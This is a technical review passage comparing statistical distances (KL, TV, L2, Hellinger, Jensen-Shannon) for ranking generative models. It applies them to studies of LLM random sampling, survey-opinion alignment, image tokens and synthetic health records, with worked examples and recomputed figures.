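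Both papers are right because they fix things in a different order. Gao and colleagues fix the models and the reference and then let the sample grow, whereas the impossibility result fixes the sample size and then allows any models, however extreme. The variance for this pair of models is about four million, which is finite, so Gao and colleagues' interval eventually becomes valid, but only with many more than a million draws. With 10,000 draws, the log ratio is usually zero for every draw, so the estimated variance is also zero and the interval is the single point 0, although the true difference is 2.

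An evaluator who can read the models' probabilities on a small space can check for this danger. If the log ratio stays between −L and L, 2L²·ln(2/δ)/ε² draws estimate the KL difference to within ε with probability 1 − δ, whatever the reference is. For A and B, L is 0.274, and about 22,000 draws give an error of at most 0.005 with 95 per cent confidence. For any comparison with Model C, L is infinite. Model C gives every outcome it can produce 2 per cent too much probability, so its likelihood is higher than a perfect model's until the first draw it cannot produce, when its likelihood drops to zero and stays there.

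Ranking by likelihood can therefore favour the worse model when the evaluator cares about TV. The following example adds numbers to one from *On Robust Hypothesis Testing with respect to the Hellinger Distance* (Modak, Balakrishnan and Suresh, 2025). The reference draws a number evenly between 0 and 1. One model draws evenly between −1 and 1, so half its output is impossible under the reference and its TV is 0.5. The other draws evenly between 0.001 and 1.001 and has a TV of 0.001. A single held-out draw below 0.001 gives the second model a likelihood of zero, so the first model ranks higher despite its much larger TV. With 1,000 held-out draws, this happens 63 per cent of the time.

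*A Theoretical Framework* proves that, in general, likelihood cannot rank models by TV within any constant factor. It can if at least one candidate's probabilities are all within a small relative error of the reference's. This assumption is reasonable when comparing two strong models, but not when the candidates vary in quality.

### Ranking by TV within a factor of three

The number of samples needed to estimate TV grows with the size of the outcome space, but the number needed to choose a model not much worse than the best one does not. *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (Bousquet, Kane and Moran, 2019) credits the method for choosing such a model to Yatracos (1985). For two models, the method has four steps.

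1. Find the set S of all outcomes to which q₁ gives more probability than q₂.
2. Add up the probability of S under each model.
3. Count the share of the held-out draws that fall in S.
4. Choose the model whose probability for S is closer to that share.

For Models A and B, S contains the five common outcomes that A raises and the 500 rare outcomes that B lowers. A gives S probability 0.53, B gives it 0.44, and the reference gives it 0.50. The method ranks A above B when the observed share of draws in S is above 0.485, which happens in 95 per cent of samples of 3,000 draws. The same comparison puts C ahead of both A and B, so the method recovers the full TV ranking. Comparing C with A takes about 9,400 draws for the same reliability.

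The guarantee follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose the method picks q₁. The two models' probabilities for S differ by exactly TV(q₁, q₂), and the observed share is at least as close to q₁'s, so q₂'s must be off by at least half that difference. But q₂ can be off by at most its own TV from p plus the sampling error g in the observed share. So TV(q₁, q₂) is at most 2·TV(q₂, p) + 2g, and

TV(q₁, p) ≤ TV(q₁, q₂) + TV(q₂, p) ≤ 3·TV(q₂, p) + 2g

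About 74,000 draws are enough to keep 2g below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, whether the possible outcomes are the faces of a die or all 500-token texts. With M candidate models, the number of draws needed grows only logarithmically with M.

A factor of three is a loose guarantee, since B's TV is only twice A's. The method orders those two correctly because S happens to capture all of each model's error. It can also go wrong, as in this example:

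| Outcome | Reference | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| c | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| d | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| TV | | 0.14 | 0.06 |

F gives more probability than G to the outcomes a and b, which make up the set S. The reference gives S probability 0.56, F gives it 0.60 and G gives it 0.50. The method picks F because its total is closer to the reference's, although F's TV from the reference is more than twice G's. Compared with G, F puts the extra probability mainly on a, while the reference puts it on b, and the total for S doesn't show this difference.

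With four outcomes, the evaluator could avoid the mistake by counting how often each one appears. On a very large space, most outcomes never appear twice in the sample, so the evaluator cannot tell from the draws where within S the probability lies. Bousquet and colleagues use this to prove that no method that must choose one of the two models can guarantee a factor below 3 with a sample size that does not depend on the space. If the method may return a new distribution, such as a mixture of the candidates, the best factor is 2, but this does not help an evaluator who has to rank the candidates themselves.

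*Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to distances defined as the largest gap in average score over some class of bounded scores. TV is the case where the class contains every score between 0 and 1. Each such distance either can be estimated to any accuracy, with a sample size that works for all models and references, or can be ranked within a factor of 3 and no better. Which case applies depends on how many outcomes can have their scores raised or lowered independently by a fixed margin within the class. *A Theoretical Framework* had proved this only for yes-or-no tests. Extending it to graded scores required a proof that samples estimate all the average scores at once as accurately as theory allows, because earlier proofs lost a factor of two in accuracy, which breaks the argument.

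On a finite space, about n/ε² draws are enough to estimate all these distances, as for TV, so the factor of 3 limits only evaluators with too few draws for the size of their space. Aiyer and colleagues leave open how fast the required number of draws grows as the factor falls from 3 to 1, the question that matters most for ranking on large finite spaces.

### Hellinger distance

*A Theoretical Framework* notes that no method can rank models by Hellinger distance within a factor of about 1.12, and leaves open whether any constant factor is possible. Modak and colleagues place the best factor for H² between 3.41 and 5.83, which means between 1.85 and 2.41 for H.

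The upper figure comes from a test that they credit to Baraud. Let m(x) be the average of q₁(x) and q₂(x). The test averages

√(q₁(x)/m(x)) − √(q₂(x)/m(x))

over the held-out draws, adds H²(q₂, m) − H²(q₁, m), and chooses q₁ if the result is positive. When both models are close to the reference, the expected result is about twice the difference between their H² values. Each draw contributes at most √2 in either direction, so one draw cannot decide the comparison as it can with likelihood.

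For the lower figure, suppose a huge space is split into two halves. Model 1 spreads its probability evenly over the right half and Model 2 over the left. The reference spreads half its probability evenly over the right and puts the other half evenly on a tiny, randomly chosen fraction of the outcomes on the left. H² is 0.29 between the reference and Model 1, and almost 1 between the reference and Model 2. A sample with no repeated outcomes looks like an even spread over the whole space. The mirror-image reference, which is closer to Model 2, produces samples that look the same, so no test can use such a sample to pick the closer model more reliably than guessing.

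Each method orders Models A and B by its own distance with fairly few draws:

| Method | Distance | Model it picks | Draws to pick it in 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out likelihood | KL | A | 810 |
| Difference of squared L2 | L2 | B | 1,600 |
| Comparison on the set S | TV | A | 3,000 |
| Baraud's test | Hellinger | A | 820 |

Few draws are needed because the evaluator can use the models' probabilities to see where the two models differ. Baraud's test needs almost as many draws as likelihood here, since KL and H² are nearly proportional when all relative errors are small. It also works with Model C, where the likelihood interval does not.

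### Samples from both sides

If evaluators can only sample the models as well, they cannot compute held-out likelihood. They can still compare models by squared L2 distance, because the rate at which draws match gives an unbiased estimate of every term that does not cancel in the comparison. For other distances, evaluators often train a classifier to tell reference draws from model draws and estimate the distance from how well it performs.

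The Jensen–Shannon divergence suits this approach. Let D(x) be the classifier's probability that x came from the reference. Its score is

1 + ½·E_p[ log₂ D(x) ] + ½·E_q[ log₂(1 − D(x)) ]

The best classifier has D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), and its expected score equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms. Any other classifier has a lower expected score, so its score on held-out samples estimates a lower bound on the divergence.

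TV has a similar formula. The classifier flags every outcome with D(x) above some threshold, and the estimate is the share of reference draws it flags minus the share of model draws it flags. The expected value of this estimate is the difference between the reference's and the model's probabilities of one event, so it cannot exceed TV.

Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGraph Discrepancy*, tried both versions on models that generate graphs (networks of nodes and edges). They describe each graph by several lists of numbers, such as how many neighbours its nodes have or how often small patterns of four or five nodes occur. They use half the data to choose the description that best separates real from generated graphs and to fit a classifier, then compute the score on the other half. The main version reports the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Its exact values for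 Models A, B and C would be 0.036, 0.073 and 0.100, which ranks them in the same order as Hellinger distance does.

Krimmel and colleagues prefer the Jensen–Shannon version because it tracked known changes in quality more closely. On three sets of artificial graphs, they compared each score with the share of valid graphs that a model produced at different stages of training. The correlations were 0.98, 0.92 and 0.87 for Jensen–Shannon and 0.95, 0.86 and 0.70 for TV. They have no definite explanation but suggest two possible reasons. Choosing a threshold adds noise to the TV estimate, and standard classifiers are trained to maximise likelihood, which is the Jensen–Shannon score, rather than the gap that TV needs. Both reasons concern how easy the distance is to estimate, not which distance best describes the harm a model's errors do, so an evaluator who needs TV's guarantee on events can still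 use the TV version and accept a looser bound.

Classifier scores, like binning, can miss more of one model's error than of another's, so a lower score does not prove that a model is better.

Krimmel and colleagues found an example in lobster graphs, which contain no triangles. The model ESGG scored a perfect 0 on a description based on triangles but 0.71 on counts of five-node patterns. Taking the highest score over several descriptions catches such an error only if at least one of them reflects it. The classifier matters too, since replacing theirs with logistic regression gave looser and noisier bounds. Their scores stabilized only above about 256 graphs. A fair comparison therefore needs the same sample size, descriptions and classifier for every model.

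## Which distance published evaluations use

The choice of distance mostly depends on the field. Researchers who ask a language model to sample from a stated distribution usually report TV. Those who compare models with survey answers use TV, Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger or Wasserstein distance. Researchers working on image tokens and synthetic health records tend to use Hellinger. None of the evaluations below ranks models by L2.

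*A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher et al., 2024) compares sliced Wasserstein distance, the accuracy of a trained classifier, maximum mean discrepancy and the Fréchet Inception Distance on models of decision-making and of medical X-rays, and finds that they can give different results on the same samples. The guide does not cover TV, L2 or Hellinger distance by name, but classifier accuracy is related to TV, and L2 is a special case of maximum mean discrepancy. In one of the guide's examples, on images of handwritten digits, two models of very different complexity both gave a classifier accuracy of 1.0, which means TV is close to 1 for both and cannot rank them.

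### Sampling from a stated distribution

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) asks 18 families of open language models for a random integer between 1 and N, with N up to 100, so the reference is uniform. It computes each integer's probability directly, by adding up the probabilities that the model writes each of the integer's usual spellings and then stops, so the results have no sampling noise. The main score is TV, because it can be read as the share of probability on the wrong integers. The paper also reports the entropy deficit, log N minus the model's entropy, which equals the KL divergence from the model to the uniform distribution.

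The two scores name different winners. These are three base models (models without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches them to follow requests) at N = 30:

| Base model | Valid replies | TV | Entropy deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 99.5% | 0.063 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.9% | 0.079 | 0.026 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 0.061 | 0.012 |

Ansari scores only valid replies and excludes models whose replies are valid less than 10 per cent of the time, which removes Mistral. Of the remaining models, OLMo ranks first under TV and Llama ranks first under entropy deficit. OLMo's most probable number has probability 0.045, which is 35 per cent above its target, so the numbers it over-produces account for at most about a third of its entropy deficit. The rest must come from numbers it under-produces, at least one of which it returns at most about half as often as it should.

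The disagreement disappears if invalid replies count as an extra outcome with reference probability zero. OLMo's TV is then at most 0.068 and Llama's at least 0.079. Hellinger distance gives the same order, with at most 0.135 for OLMo and at least 0.145 for Llama. These bounds follow from the published deficits, because H² is between 0.23 and 0.5 times the deficit when no number's probability is more than 37 per cent above its reference value. Mistral's TV rises to 0.97.

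OLMo's lead is still small. When Ansari ran the same models on two machines with different number formats, the median TV between the resulting distributions was 0.019 at temperature 1, more than the 0.016 gap between OLMo and Llama.

Instruction tuning has a much larger effect. In all 15 pairs that Ansari could compare, the tuned model was further from uniform than the base model. Gemma-3-4b's TV rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum for 30 outcomes, because the tuned model answers 17 nearly every time. The choice of distance hardly matters when differences are this large.

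Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave models lists of weights over two to five options and collected 200 replies per list. They chose TV because it is symmetric, stays finite and bounds the difference between the probabilities that two distributions give any event. For two options, we can recover a model's frequencies from the published TV if we assume that the model picks the more likely option too often, as their other results suggest. The table shows the recomputed scores for a fair coin and a 70/30 choice.

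| Model | TV, fair coin | TV, 70/30 | Mean TV | Mean H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.055 | 0.295 | 0.175 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.269 | 0.140 | 0.205 | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.455 | 0.300 | 0.378 | 0.401 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.473 |

Gemini beats Llama under TV but loses to it under Hellinger distance, which heavily penalizes nearly missing an option. In the 70/30 task, Gemini gave the less likely option only once in 200 replies. L2 ranks the models the same way as TV because it equals √2·TV when there are two options. Neither ranking is secure with this many replies. The gap in mean TV is 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.026. Gemini's Hellinger distance on the 70/30 task is 0.356, but it would have been 0.404 without that single reply for the less likely option.

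The distance also affects which task looks hardest for a given model. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time on a task with weights of 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and on another with weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05. The second failure is worse by TV (0.60 against 0.50) and Hellinger distance (0.61 against 0.54). The first is slightly worse by L2 (0.707 against 0.696), because the missing probability is all on one option.

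Jang and colleagues found that models do much better when asked to describe the distribution. When asked for a list of 20 draws in a single reply, GPT-4o had a mean TV of 0.03 over five tasks, compared with 0.52 when each draw came from a separate reply. A perfect sampler with 200 draws would average about 0.04 on these tasks, so the lists match the distribution more closely than random draws should. For five equally likely options, ten lists together gave a TV of exactly zero, which independent draws would do about once in 28,000 attempts. The model builds the list to fit the distribution, and the order of items was almost the same in every list, so a low score here is no evidence that the model can sample.

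*Flipping Against All Odds* tests models on 101 coins, with the probability of a 1 rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. It takes 100 flips of each coin from the model and adds up the 101 TVs. Because of sampling noise, even a perfect sampler would score about 3.1. Llama-3.1-70B scored 19.8 on average over four ways of wording the prompt. It scored 6.1 with a method in which the model only accepts or rejects coin flips proposed by a program, so noise could account for up to half of that score. The wording changes the ranking of models more than any choice of distance could. Llama was the worst of four models, with 25.4, when the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, and the best, with 12.5, when it stated both probabilities.

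*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) also uses mean TV, for coins and biased dice. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* instead uses the Wasserstein distance, a KL estimate and pass-or-fail tests, with 1,000 draws per distribution. Most of its 15 distributions are over ordered numbers, where a near miss should be penalized less than a far one. The pass rates barely help rank the models, because ten of the eleven passed no test when each draw came from a separate request.

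### Survey answers

A survey question has few options, so the outcome space is small, but the reference distribution comes from a sample of respondents. Jang and colleagues used 100 questions with five-point scales from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. In the standard method, GPT-4o answers each question 100 times, each time in the role of a person with a given age, income, party and other traits.

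| Method | Mean TV from the survey |
|---|---|
| One reply per simulated person | 0.46 |
| The same, with option order and wording varied | 0.36 |
| One request for the whole distribution | 0.22 |

A perfect sampler with 100 draws would have a TV of at most about 0.08, so sampling noise does not explain these gaps. The improvement from varying the prompt needs a further check. The standard method gives nearly the same answer every time, and Jang and colleagues point out that almost any added spread would therefore lower TV. They show that varying the prompt also brings the difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real one.

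*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a mean TV of 0.204 for GPT-4 when it was asked to state the distribution of a group's opinions. Human annotators who guessed the opinions of other people had a mean TV of 0.250.

Some evaluators use the probabilities of the answer tokens without rescaling them. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), the base model gave almost no probability to any valid answer, which makes half the sum of absolute differences about 0.5 for any survey distribution. The fine-tuned model averaged 0.45, so the two look almost equally good. Adding the extra symbol for invalid replies would put the base model's TV near 1.

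Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compare language models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, using token probabilities instead of samples. They report Jensen–Shannon divergence, Hellinger distance and a Wasserstein-based score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The three measures give different results on the study's main finding, that models represent views on religion worse than other views. The Wasserstein score falls from 95.2 per cent on other views to 90.2 per cent on religion for GPT-4o-mini, and from 94.6 to 89.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Hellinger distance rises by only 0.008 for GPT-4o-mini and falls by 0.019 for Gemini, and Jensen–Shannon divergence falls slightly for both.

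The number of options may be part of the reason. The Wasserstein score divides the distance by the number of options minus one. Moving 10 per cent of the answers to a neighbouring option therefore changes the score by 0.10 on a yes-or-no question and by 0.025 on a question with five options, while TV is 0.10 for both. If the religious questions have fewer options, they will score worse for the same amount of misplaced probability.

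Shankar and colleagues also tested prompts in local languages. For Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka, switching from English to Sinhala cut the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.47 to 0.32, but the mean Hellinger distance fell only from 0.49 to 0.47. They conclude that local languages improve the overlap between the distributions while deeper probability shifts remain. A simpler explanation is that the two averages weight the questions differently. On any one question, the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits is between H² and 1.44·H², so its mean behaves like an average of squared distances and depends heavily on the worst questions. The Sinhala prompts probably improved some very bad answers and barely changed the typical one.

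Their table also gives Llama 3.2 in Taiwan a Wasserstein score of 0.95 and a Hellinger distance of 0.86. These two values can't describe the same questions unless the questions have at least 15 options or so. An H of 0.86 implies a TV of at least 0.74. All of that probability has to move at least one position, which limits the Wasserstein score to about 0.75 on a four-option question. The Wasserstein column probably covers the non-religious questions, for which Shankar and colleagues report scores above 0.91.

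*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses TV for questions with unordered options and normalised Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered ones. This is sensible because mistaking "agree" for "strongly agree" is a smaller error than mistaking it for "strongly disagree".

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares models with security experts. The models look close to the experts under Jensen–Shannon divergence but much worse under a score of 1/(1 + χ²), because they give too much probability to rare options. If 1 per cent of experts chose an option and the model chooses it 6 per cent of the time, that option adds 0.25 to χ² but only 0.025 to TV. Part of the contrast is only a difference in scale, though, and the choice of measure affects a ranking only if it changes the order of the models.

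### Counts of image and music tokens

There are too many possible images and songs to count, so evaluators count their parts instead. Regol and Coates's synthetic benchmark avoids this problem by giving discrete diffusion models an exact reference distribution, but researchers working with real data usually have only samples from both the model and the data distribution.

Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, use a tokenizer that turns each image into 128 codes from a codebook of 4,096. Their score is the average of two Hellinger distances between real and generated images, one for the frequencies of single codes and one for the frequencies of neighbouring pairs. They chose Hellinger distance after comparing how well four measures reproduced human ratings on four sets of images. On AGIQA, a set of AI-generated images, the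 normalised errors were 0.112 for Hellinger distance, 0.124 for KL, 0.135 for cosine distance and 0.148 for Wasserstein distance. The order was the same on the other three sets.

Jia and colleagues suggest that Hellinger distance performed best because it is symmetric and bounded. TV is also symmetric and bounded, but they tested neither TV nor L2. The tokenizer matters more than the distance, since replacing theirs with an older type raised the error on AGIQA from 0.112 to 0.245.

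On another set, HPDv3, the Hellinger score has a rank correlation of 0.867 with human ratings, against 0.648 for the Fréchet Inception Distance. These figures count real images as one of the ten models. For the nine generators alone, the correlations are 0.82 and 0.51. People preferred Kolors, but Flux has the best Hellinger score and Stable Diffusion 3 has the best Fréchet distance.

The result on AGIQA is less convincing. Jia and colleagues report a correlation of 0.829 for the Hellinger score, but recomputing it from their printed scores for the six generators gives only 0.54. The same calculation for the Fréchet distance gives 0.26 instead of the reported 0.771, so the Hellinger score still has the higher correlation.

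They also say that their score stabilises at around 1,000 images, which seems optimistic for comparing good models. With 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images, even a perfect model would have a Hellinger distance of about 0.09 on single codes alone, if the tokens are independent and all the codes are in common use. The published scores on HPDv3 are much lower, at 0.040 for Flux and 0.036 for real images. Either the samples were much larger (about 6,000 images on each side under the same assumptions) or the images use only a small part of the codebook. The score of the real images is a practical noise floor, and Flux is only 0.004 above it.

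*A Continuous Time Framework for Discrete Denoising Models* (2022) used the same idea earlier, to evaluate a diffusion model trained on music. A song has 256 time steps, each with one of 128 notes or a rest, so there are about 10⁵⁴⁰ possible songs. The model receives the first two bars and generates the other fourteen. The evaluation uses the Hellinger distance between the note frequencies of the generated and real music, along with the proportion of generated notes that never occur in the real continuation. Both metrics ignore order, so a model that shuffled the notes of the real continuation would get a perfect score.

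The noise floor is high here if the frequencies come from one song at a time. Two independent sets of 224 notes drawn from the same distribution over ten pitches would differ by a Hellinger distance of about 0.10, and real notes depend on each other, which usually adds to the noise.

### Synthetic health records

Hospitals and researchers use synthetic patient records to share data without exposing real patients, and evaluations compare these records with a table of real ones. *Comprehensive evaluation framework for synthetic tabular data in health* computes the Hellinger distance for each column because it works for numerical and categorical columns, runs from 0 to 1, and is less sensitive to extreme values than Wasserstein distance or KL. *A method for generating synthetic longitudinal health data* uses the Hellinger distance to compare how often each type of medical event occurs, because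 it is bounded and easy to interpret.

These reasons are about convenience, and most of them apply to TV too. Some studies report both. *Gait stability prediction through synthetic time-series and vision-based data* reports one minus TV for categorical variables, where higher is better, alongside Hellinger distances, where lower is better. *CLEO closed loop framework for synthesizing medical privacy preserving tabular data* converts TV and Jensen–Shannon divergence into scores where higher is better.

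Comparing one column at a time is a form of binning and can hide serious errors. Suppose half the patients are women and 4 per cent of the women are pregnant. A generator that draws the sex and pregnancy columns independently, each with the right frequencies, gets a Hellinger distance of zero on each column, but 1 per cent of its records describe pregnant men. On the two columns together, its TV is 0.02 and its H is 0.077.

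The noise floor also varies between columns. With 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic patients, a perfect generator would have an average Hellinger distance of about 0.013 on a yes-or-no column and about 0.11 on a column with 50 equally common diagnoses. An average over columns therefore depends on how many columns have many categories, and it can be used to compare generators only on the same table with the same number of records.

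*Utility Metrics for Evaluating Synthetic Health Data Generation Methods* (El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues, 2022) compared six such scores on 30 health datasets, using three ways of generating synthetic data, including a Bayesian network and a generative adversarial network. It tested which scores ranked the generators in the same order as the performance of logistic regression models, a standard tool for predicting yes-or-no outcomes in health research. All the scores reflected this performance to some degree. The best predictors were the multivariate Hellinger distance, which compares all columns jointly, and a method that clusters real and synthetic records together. *Should we synthesize more than we need* appears to summarise the same comparison.

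El Emam and colleagues provide the most direct evidence here for Hellinger distance as a ranking tool, because they checked it against a task that people use the data for. Their result supports the joint version of the distance, but *Comprehensive evaluation framework for synthetic tabular data in health* uses the column-by-column version. The joint version needs a fitted model of the whole table, because most combinations of values occur once or never, so it partly measures how well that model fits the data. The comparison also covers only one kind of analysis, and the scores in the summary do not include TV or L2.
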